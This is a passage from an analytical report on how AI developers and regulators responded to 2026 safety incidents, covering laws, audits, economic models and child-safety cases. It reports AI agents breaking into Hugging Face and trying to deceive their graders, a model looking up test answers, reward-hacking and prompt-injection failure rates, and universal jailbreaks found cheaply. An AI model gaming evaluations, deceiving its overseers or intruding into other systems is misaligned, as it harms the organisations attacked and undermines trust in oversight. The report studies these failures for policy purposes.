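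His claim about a cover-up is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic both published reports on their own failures that included embarrassing details, and OpenAI gave up a planned product release. A company that only wanted cover could have found a less damaging way to get it. The choice between slowing down and better engineering is also partly false, since OpenAI used its September pause to search for escape routes and close them.

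Both sides have commercial interests. Mistral presents itself as the European alternative to the American labs, so it gains if customers think those labs are careless. According to Business Standard, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open-weight models whose developers trained them on other companies' outputs without permission. Such restrictions would hold back some of their competitors.

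It is reasonable to judge Mistral by the remedies Mensch recommends. The experts who graded companies for the Index failed Mistral in five of the six areas, including existential safety, which includes how a company monitors and controls the models it uses internally. They also criticised its leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI. Mistral did not answer the survey, so it may do more than its grade suggests. TecnoAndroid's article sets out the safeguards Mensch recommends but mentions no monitoring, tests or staff that Mistral has added. Evidence that Mistral has changed its practice would therefore have to come from test results, staffing figures or an outside audit rather than from the interview.

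Mensch had taken some of the steps in vicarious learning by noticing the incidents, accepting that they mattered and naming a remedy. But he blamed the incidents on other people's carelessness, which may make the remaining steps less likely. Managers who believe their own company is careful have less reason to look for the same flaw in it.

### Hugging Face and the model that helped it

As the victim of the break-in, Hugging Face had an obvious reason to change its practices, but its documented actions mostly date from the emergency. After announcing the break-in, it worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. His best-known demands were for action by OpenAI.

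Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff ran into guardrails when they tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, so they switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Studying the attack presumably triggered the guardrails because it looks much like planning one. A safety practice at the largest developers thus hindered a smaller company responding to an accident that one of those developers had caused.

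The lesson for other small companies is to arrange access to a suitable model before an attack, for instance by keeping an open-weight model ready or asking a large developer for permission to use its models in defensive work. The Axios article appeared on 23 July, too early to show whether Hugging Face had made its own arrangement permanent or strengthened its security in other ways.

Hugging Face could run GLM 5.2 without Z.ai's permission or help. An attacker could do the same, which was Singer's worry about K3. Z.ai's safety record before the incident was mixed. The Index's experts credited it with some useful preparations for responding to incidents and with being more open than other Chinese developers, but it had no published safety framework and no clear channel for whistleblowers.

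### xAI, DeepSeek and Cohere

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a safety framework before the incident, and the Index's experts considered it largely ineffective. They found no procedure connecting the framework's danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. This is the gap between formal structure and daily work that Meyer and Rowan described.

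The non-profit FAR.AI tested xAI's safeguards soon after OpenAI's disclosure. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes attempts to get four leading models to help with weapons and cyberattacks. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each model, built from publicly documented techniques. It was looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that each work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, even at a cost of more than $14,000.

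FAR.AI published these results on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in. xAI could hardly have retrained a model in that time, so the results reflect its earlier work more than its response to the break-in. If FAR.AI repeats the test on later versions of Grok, comparing the results will help show how xAI responded.

Much less is certain about DeepSeek. Its failing grade covers only the period up to 3 June, so it doesn't show what the company did afterwards. The institute said the ratings of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. If that is right, an American accident may affect them mainly by changing what Chinese regulators demand.

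Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI models to businesses, was not among the nine companies in the Index, so anyone measuring its response to the incident would first have to find out what it was doing in June. It is unknown whether the incident led to new staff, tests or audits at Cohere or DeepSeek, but that is not proof that they did nothing.

### What Gray Swan measured in December

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for weaknesses, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publicly compares models on 17 tests. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests and that Gray Swan wants to bring independent results together.

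Gray Swan's test of reward hacking is the closest to the summer's incidents. Reward hacking means using a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. K3 did this when it looked up the answers on GitHub, and OpenAI's agents were looking for answers when they broke into Hugging Face. Another test covers prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, such as a web page.

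| Test | Model | Developer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 25 scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
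| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results on reward hacking. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more often.

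The prompt-injection rates appear to give the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, which is much higher than the chance for a single attack. If every attack on a model were independent and equally likely to work, Nvidia's 94.3% would mean a success rate of about 17% per attack, compared with about 7% for Moonshot's model and 0.2% for Gemini 4 Argon. These conversions are rough because real attacks are not independent, but the differences between models remain large. The 15-attack rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

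Gray Swan says it pays for its own public tests and controls what it publishes, but it has business ties to companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* page names OpenAI and Anthropic, which did best on reward hacking, as users of its security platform. This could bias the choice of tests or mean that these companies have had more practice against Gray Swan's attacks. The results give some reassurance, because Gray Swan developed 12 new tests with Nvidia and still reported that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to prompt injection.

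Even if the figures are accurate, they can't show that the July incident changed anything, because Gray Swan published no measurement from before it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's low rates of reward hacking may come from earlier work, since Anthropic was already acting against the problem in February. Developers also take months to build a model, so one that went on sale in September may have been nearly finished when the agents broke into Hugging Face.

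The figures also do not isolate the effect of company size. Several of the smaller developers publish open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, so a difference between the groups could come from size or from openness. The models also differ in age and purpose. A company may build one model for difficult work and another to be fast and cheap, and put less safety training into the second. Google's results vary so much that one figure per company would be misleading. Nvidia is one of the world's richest companies, so its result is poor evidence that small developers neglect safety.

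Researchers could still make the missing measurement for open-weight models, because the old weights remain available. Gray Swan could run its current tests on the Kimi and GLM models released before or during July and compare the results with those of their successors. Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a useful pair because Moonshot finished K3 before the incident became public. A lower rate of reward hacking in K3.1 Pro would not prove that the incident caused the change, but if the rate stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that Moonshot had fixed the behaviour Frontier reported. Closed models can be tested this way only while the developer still offers the old version.

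### Lack of money or lack of will

Several of the companies with poor results could afford to do more. In September Mistral announced a €3 billion funding round led by Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Moonshot was reportedly on course to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. Google and Nvidia are far richer. Valuations are not cash, and AI companies spend heavily on computing power, but the hypothetical $2M-a-year testing programme from the earlier example would cost less than a thousandth of Mistral's new funding each year.

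How much a missing practice costs helps show which of the two explanations is more likely. Trials of whether an AI model helps people carry out dangerous tasks need specialists and paid participants, and a company may reasonably say that it can't afford them. Writing a whistleblowing policy or answering a 35-question survey takes a few days of staff time. The Future of Life Institute presents its recommendations as ways to raise a score with relatively modest effort, and those for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek include publishing a framework and setting up a whistleblower policy. Lack of money is an unlikely reason for a company worth billions to leave out such inexpensive measures.

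The evidence on jailbreaks supports the same conclusion. FAR.AI said that developers could prevent the weaknesses it found in Grok and Gemini with existing engineering, and that other leading companies already defended against these attacks. xAI and Google could afford this work. They may have lacked people with the right experience or put speed or fewer refusals ahead of stronger safeguards, but we can't distinguish these reasons from test results alone.

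"Lack of will" covers several attitudes. Mistral's leaders seem to think others exaggerate some of the risks, while the institute believes the Chinese developers leave the matter to their government. Other managers may accept that the danger is real but expect someone else to bear the loss. A free testing tool would do little to change any of these attitudes. Better evidence might persuade the doubters, and a demand from a regulator or a large customer might get the rest to act.

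Money is a more plausible obstacle for developers with a few dozen staff, but the Index includes no developers that small. The institute mainly selects companies that have built the most capable models, and even its lowest scorer raised billions of euros this year. No comparable grades exist for a fifteen-person company that adapts an open-weight model and sells it to hospitals or schools, so there is no baseline for judging whether the incident changed how such a company works.

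## Which developers the new laws, audits and shared tools reach

A fifteen-person company that adapts an open-weight model also falls outside most of the duties in American AI safety law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI, and each law imposes its heaviest duties only on companies above a size threshold. All three predate the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot have caused them.

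### What the laws require, and of whom

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) together had revenue above $500M in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It may not punish employees who report serious dangers. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments for the public and regularly inform the state about risks from the models it uses internally.

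New York overhauled its RAISE Act in early 2026. The act now uses the same two thresholds, as does Illinois' SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, five days before the break-in. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois is the first state to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. Audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Fines are up to $1M for a first violation and $3M for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue.

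These laws might not have required OpenAI to report the July incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or more than $1bn of damage, and the break-in caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to trick the software that graded them, so this provision could apply, but a lawyer could argue either side. A smaller developer with a milder incident, such as Kimi K3's search for answers on GitHub, would probably not have to report it.

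The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, and no revenue threshold. Developers of models above the threshold must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose models mainly have to provide documentation and adopt a copyright policy, and the Act waives part of the documentation for open-weight models. Small firms get simpler ways to comply but no exemption. A company that adapts someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

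Two California bills introduced in 2025 cover AI auditing and certification. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. SB 813, as first proposed, would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would gain some protection in court. Small developers could apply, but they would have to pay for certification.

The main new commitment after the summer's incidents was the White House accord of 29 September. The Associated Press reported that six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

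| Developer | 2025 revenue above $500M, with affiliates | Full duties under the state laws | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | For any model above 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | For any model above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| DeepSeek | Unclear, since a hedge fund under common control counts | Unclear | No |
| Mistral | Probably not | Probably outside | No |
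| Moonshot | Probably not | Probably outside | No |
| Z.ai | Probably not | Probably outside | No |
| Cohere | Probably not | Probably outside | No |
| Fifteen-person company adapting an open-weight model | No | Outside | No |

The "probably" entries are estimates, and they could change quickly because the laws' thresholds are based on the previous year's revenue and these companies are growing fast. Foreign developers are not exempt. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use. But the laws would be much harder to enforce against a Chinese company whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

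xAI is the only company with a failing grade in the AI Safety Index that signed the accord. Apart from xAI and Nvidia, the accord covers only the four largest developers, which already had most of the practices it asks for.

### Whether to exempt small developers

Cost is the simplest argument for a threshold. A testing programme costing the hypothetical $2M a year would take 0.4% of revenue at a company on the $500M line and 20% at a company with revenue of $10M. If the law required both to run one, the smaller company might close or sell itself to a larger rival, leaving fewer competitors.

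The other argument is that the danger comes mainly from the most advanced systems. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training their models. The events of 2026 give this argument some support, since the models that broke into other organisations' systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. But those companies also had the records and staff to discover what their models had done, and smaller developers may have had incidents that nobody found.

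Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus, estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If a capability is dangerous enough to regulate when OpenAI first develops it, a company outside the law may release it in an open-weight model a year later. Users can also remove many of the safeguards on such a model. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

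More developers will owe the basic duties, such as reporting incidents, as more models cross the computing threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But the threshold may still miss models that reach the same abilities with less computing power, and the revenue threshold would still exempt many developers from the framework and the audit. Revenue indicates whether a company can pay for precautions, but it is a poor measure of what the company's model can do, especially when the company gives the model away.

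Legislators could instead decide which developers each duty covers based on how much it costs to comply. Reporting an incident or protecting a whistleblower costs little, so there is little reason to exempt anyone who trains a powerful model, and the state laws mostly follow this logic. Deciding who should have to undergo annual audits is harder. Regulators in other industries have given small firms extra time to comply rather than a permanent exemption, as American meat inspectors did in the 1990s.

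### Aidan Gomez and the charge of a cartel

After the summer's incidents, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. He acknowledged that some of the second step was legally difficult and would need government support. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, replied that the more important question is who writes the rules.

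In an essay on Cohere's website the next day, Gomez called this a cartel. He agreed that AI's risks are real and that it needs guardrails, but he objected to a few dominant companies setting both the safety standards and the pace for everyone. His main precedent is the American securities regulator's 1975 decision to designate three firms as recognised credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Gomez also cites the exemption from competition law that European carmakers won in 1985, after arguing that safety required them to control who could sell and repair their cars.

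Cohere's CEO told an investment summit in Toronto that Amodei's call for looser antitrust rules should raise red flags (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He wanted the public and governments to find the solutions, consulting industry and coordinating globally.

Others suspected a commercial motive. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes required evaluators as a way to raise rivals' costs, because a burden Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would stifle new companies. It also questions the evaluators' independence, because METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

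The laws now in force weaken the charge about costs. Their most expensive duties fall on companies with more than $500M in revenue, so the rivals whose costs rise most are OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Yet Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's proposal. Their support is weak evidence about their motives, because members of a cartel would support the proposal, but so would frightened competitors who wanted assurance that the others would slow down too.

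Some answers to charges of this kind predate Gomez's essay. In August, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) answered the investor David Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Simon Willison quotes a July statement from Anthropic that bears on the fear that large companies want to outlaw open-weight competitors. Anthropic said it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, although it does want a crackdown on large-scale copying of its models' outputs. Gomez has an interest of his own, because slower progress at the frontier may come with rules that Cohere would have to meet as it grows.

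His warning about antitrust still seems right. Companies that are legally allowed to agree to slow down could also agree on other things, and a small developer outside the agreement would have no vote. The rating-agency example is a reason to design audits better, not to abandon them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes some of the necessary precautions. It lets any competent auditor do the work, forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, much as bond issuers paid the rating agencies.

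### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Many small companies build on a larger company's model, so a rule for one affects the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this relationship as a game. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels. A "generalist" then builds a general-purpose model, choosing how much to invest in performance and safety. A "specialist" adapts the model for one use, such as health care, and can improve both. The two companies share the revenue from the product, but if either walks away, neither earns anything.

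In the paper's basic example, performance and safety do not affect each other's cost, so we can follow safety alone. Call the generalist's investment *g* and the finished product's safety *s*. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which they split equally, and the cost of investing rises with the square of the amount:

- generalist's payoff = 0.5*s* − *g*²
- specialist's payoff = 0.5*s* − (*s* − *g*)²

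Without regulation, the generalist and the specialist each invest in safety until another unit would cost more than the half unit of revenue it brings, which happens at 0.25. The product's safety is therefore 0.5. If the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4 and makes only the specialist responsible, the generalist can invest nothing, knowing that the specialist must supply the whole 0.4 to sell anything. The generalist saves more on costs than it loses in revenue, so safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the product exceeded the requirement without the rule.

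| Rule | Generalist invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Finished product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Generalist must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5, finished product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

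In this example, the rule on the specialist backfires if the required level is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by investing as before, and above 0.5 the product ends up safer than it was. The specialist, which is often the smaller company, bears the loss.

The last row shows a rule that benefits both companies. Each would gain if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a binding rule. Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this type has some weak rule on the specialist that backfires, provided both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. Letting the companies negotiate how to share revenue did not remove the problem in their simulations. A rule on the generalist alone never backfired.

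Under this model, the state laws target the right companies, because they regulate those that train frontier models and mostly leave specialists alone. The model gives more reason to worry about weak rules for companies that deploy AI in schools or clinics. However, it assumes that enforcement is perfect and that a specialist can only add safety. In practice, as the paper acknowledges, adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards.

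### A model with competition

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find the backfiring effect. His model has one provider and at least two competing firms that use its AI, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally chooses how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money, but the provider loses nothing directly. It invests in safety because firms will pay more for a safer model.

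Safety training becomes less valuable as the amount grows, so each firm has a target level, written *k*ₘ, beyond which more training is not worth the cost. The provider's training counts for less than the firm's own because it is less specific to the firm's work. If *P* is what the provider's training is worth to the firm, the firm adds

*k* = *k*ₘ − *P*, or nothing if *P* is already above *k*ₘ.

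Suppose the target is 100 units. If the provider contributes 60, each firm adds 40. If the provider then raises its contribution to 80, each firm cuts its own to 20 and the total stays at 100. The provider's extra work makes the product safer only after its contribution passes 100, when the firms are contributing nothing.

This explains why a weak rule does no harm here. The firms already make up whatever the provider leaves out, so requiring them to reach 90 changes nothing and gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. In Laufer's model, the specialist adds 0.25 however little the generalist has done, unless a rule forces it to do more. Checking whether small companies test more after switching to a less safe provider could show which description is more accurate. A company that cannot tell how safe its provider's model is would have trouble behaving as Tsoy assumes.

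In Tsoy's model, each firm tends to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. But competition also reduces profits, which can leave firms less reason to invest. The AI provider may invest too little because it bargains over fees and captures only part of the benefit. A minimum standard for either side never lowers total safety, though a strict one can make firms stop using the AI or drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider could address its underinvestment without cutting its profits.

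Neither model shows whether small developers should be exempt. Tsoy assumes that all firms are alike, so none is too small to afford to meet the target, and he excludes catastrophic risks. In both models, everyone knows the costs and benefits of safety from the start, so an incident can't change anyone's mind about them.

### Free tools and the lesson of software signing

Small developers can also adopt safety practices without any law. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers lack strong enough incentives to adopt them. A free tool solves part of this problem by lowering the cost.

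Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform will be a useful test of whether shared tools reach small developers, because Nvidia supplies developers of every size and gains when they build more AI agents. It is still unclear how many small developers use the platform or keep its protections switched on. Downloads would be weak evidence of safer practice, since Frontier Security used the British institute's free Inspect software to test Kimi K3 and still left a route to the internet open.

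The spread of HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, shows how well a free tool can work. In late 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing the necessary certificates free and automatically. The encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox rose from about 40% then to about 80% by early 2020. Many hosting companies installed the certificates for their customers, so owners of small sites often did not have to decide whether to adopt HTTPS. Google's Chrome browser also contributed to the rise when it began labelling unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018. Because these percentages count page loads, they mostly reflect popular sites and do not measure adoption by small ones.

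Software signing is a closer comparison because it involves a salient incident. A signature lets users check who published a program. In 2020 investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that thousands of organisations had installed. The attack drew attention to signing, although SolarWinds had signed the infected update. Free signing tools followed in 2021.

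*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) measured how publishers signed software on four sites that distribute it, including Hugging Face. A site's policy affected signing far more than news of attacks did. Requiring signatures increased their number, and better tools improved their quality. Publishers who started signing also tended to continue, as one would expect when most of the work is at the start. The study did not compare small firms with large ones, but many of the publishers were individuals or small teams. For AI, the equivalent policy would be for Hugging Face to require test results from anyone who uploads a model.

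### Suppliers, customers and insurers

A company that builds on another's model inherits that model's safety training without reading about an accident or hiring anyone. How much it inherits depends on the supplier. In Gray Swan's December tests, prompt injection succeeded far more often against Nvidia's open-weight model than against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Choosing a supplier may therefore be a small company's most important safety decision. Retraining the model can remove some of the protection, though Bengio and colleagues consider careful filtering of the original training data the hardest safeguard to remove. Gray Swan tested the suppliers' models, so its results do not show how much protection remains in small companies' products.

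Customers can demand more than the law does. Gomez says that Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. Before signing a contract, buyers like these can insist on test results, audits or prompt notice of incidents. This pressure is weaker on a developer that sells to schools or individual consumers, who have less expertise and less bargaining power. Contracts are usually private, so it is hard to measure whether such terms have spread among small developers since July.

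Insurers have an interest in precautions because they pay when precautions fail. An insurer could charge careful developers less, which would give a small firm a reason to keep testing after its fear has faded. But insurers need accident records to set prices, and AI has few, so some may prefer to avoid the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has offered wording that excludes harm from generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that excludes this harm has no reason to inspect the developer. It is not known whether any small developer has improved its testing to get cover. Insurance would also do little about the largest accidents unless the law required firms to buy it, because a firm has little reason to insure against damage beyond what it is worth.

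## Child-safety incidents at image-generator and companion-chatbot companies

Before the Hugging Face incident, two cases of harm to children had put small AI companies under pressure. One began with a non-profit's training data for image generators, and the other with a lawsuit against a start-up that makes companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. Some of the largest developers sold similar products, so safety practices could spread from small companies to large ones as well as from large to small.

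### A contaminated training set

LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion captioned images on the web, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, checked the list for known images of child sexual abuse and found many hundreds. The technology news site 404 Media reported a total of more than 3,000 suspected images, of which outside organisations confirmed about a third.

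LAION took the list offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned version the following August. Anyone training a new model could easily switch to the cleaned list, but models already trained on the old one stayed the same. David Thiel, who led the work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, therefore urged reputable sites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reports that he gave Civitai, a site where users share image models, as an example. The start-up Runway did not remove that version from Hugging Face until August 2024, and copies remained available elsewhere.

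Civitai was already changing its rules when Thiel's Stanford report appeared. About two weeks earlier, 404 Media had published an investigation into abusive images people were making on the site. According to 404 Media, Civitai began within days to alter requests for sexual images so that the results would not contain children. OctoML, which supplied computing power for Civitai's image generation, first added its own filter and then stopped working with Civitai. Bad publicity about its own site and pressure from a supplier are better explanations for Civitai's first safeguards than the Stanford report, which came too late to have prompted them.

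### What the signatories promised and did

In April 2024 Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to fight child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology, announced the Safety by Design commitments. Companies promised to clean their training data, test whether their models could produce abuse images, keep harmful models off their platforms and publish their progress. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists ten signatories, ranging from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to Civitai and Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios. Invoke, a small company that sells image-generation software, joined in July.

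Thorn recommended that every signatory report quarterly. Portnoff explains in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed, while the others chose to report annually. The public therefore learned more, and sooner, about these three small companies than about the largest developers.

In October 2024, Civitai and Metaphysic both told Thorn that they had made no further progress since July. Both cited other priorities, and Metaphysic was in the middle of raising money (Thorn, 2025). They kept their existing safeguards running but evidently had little capacity to add new ones.

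Civitai had the hardest task, because it hosts models that other people make. Thorn listed what Civitai still had to do in July 2024, and *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) describes where the company stood in April 2025.

| Missing at Civitai in July 2024 | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Checks on the images its hosted models generate | Working, with detectors that Civitai rates as 75 to 80% accurate |
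| Warnings to users who look for abuse images | Working for image requests but not for site searches |
| Reliable labelling of AI-generated images | Partial, since users can strip the labels out |
| Matching of uploads against verified lists of abuse images | Not started, though Civitai was seeking a licence |
| Child-safety tests of new models before hosting | Not started |
| Child-safety tests of models already on the site | Early research only |
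| Child-safety information from people who upload models | Not started |

Civitai had finished most of the work that filters and human moderators could do, but it had not started routinely testing models, which it said needed more hardware than it had. Moderation tools already took about a quarter of its development time and nearly 20% of its payroll. None of the large signatories gave Thorn a comparable figure, but the same team would be a negligible share of Google's payroll.

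Invoke's spending fits the earlier prediction that practices last more easily when most of the cost comes at the start. Its total investment in protective tools reached $100,000 by October 2024, $224,000 by January 2025 and $244,000 by April. Quarterly spending fell from $124,000 to $20,000 once Invoke had built its own monitor for users' requests, and the monitor kept running. The drop could also mean that Invoke was losing interest, since it still had no check on the images its hosted service produced.

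Metaphysic had a better reason for leaving out regular testing, since it trained its models on film studios' footage, had people review every piece of data and let nobody outside the company use them. Even so, it planned to start regular tests in early 2025, but by April it had completed only two trial exercises.

Mistral said that it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before adding child-safety information to its model documentation. A pending law can give a company a reason to wait, even if it may eventually force the company to act. Mistral also had not confirmed what protections its image supplier, Black Forest Labs, had in place.

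These lists of unfinished work unfairly make the small companies look worse than the large ones, because Thorn published them only for companies that agreed to the analysis, which were Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic described only the work they had done, and Thorn verified none of it.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) found that, across the industry, sites that host models did not consistently test them before hosting them, and developers of open-weight models almost never built in durable labels. Thorn has since tried to make the commitments less dependent on goodwill by turning them into a standard of the IEEE, the engineering body that sets the Wi-Fi standards. In September 2025 the working group voted to send its draft to a ballot. An IEEE standard is voluntary too, but customers and legislators can refer to it in contracts and laws.

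### What payment companies added

In May 2025 Civitai lost the ability to take card payments. From 23 May, users could no longer buy memberships or the site's currency, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai had already restricted some adult content at its card processor's request, but the processor was not satisfied.

That same week Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. It told users that specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so the payment companies may not have been the only cause, though they did set the one-week deadline.

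The ban was a large change. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) describes a survey of 221,304 items on Civitai, of which 33,804, or about 15%, imitated real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that models made to imitate real people overwhelmingly targeted women. The number of these models had risen sharply in August 2024, after the release of Flux, an image model that was cheap to customise. Civitai had signed the commitments four months earlier, but they concern children and did little about the imitation of adults.

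Payment companies thus got a quick result on a problem related to child safety, while the testing of models was still unfinished. This is probably typical of their influence. A payment company has its own reputation to protect and can easily demand that a website remove a category of content, but it is less able to judge whether the website tests its models properly. Its demands may also cover lawful material, and users have no say in them.

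The pressure also reached at least one competitor. In July 2025 the model-sharing site Tensor.Art restricted its content, citing card organisations and regulators. It depended on the same kind of supplier as Civitai, so it had reason to act even without Civitai's example. However, some of the banned models moved to Hugging Face, where an investigation cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* found about 5,000 of them.

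Richer companies may be harder to pressure. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image tools after people used them to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. xAI had not signed the Safety by Design commitments. One of its first steps was to limit image generation on X, its social network, to paying subscribers, so it evidently could still take payments.

### Character.AI and the lawsuits

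In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the start-up Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users but far less money and fewer staff than OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT sued OpenAI over his death.

In 2023 journalists reported that a chatbot from Chai, a smaller company, had encouraged a man to end his life, as Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) note in *Playing Games with My Heart*. Character.AI did not announce its best-known early safeguard, a message directing users at risk to a crisis line, until the day Garcia sued. The lawsuit against the company seems to have had more effect than news of a death linked to a competitor's product.

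| Date | Company | Change | Recent pressure |
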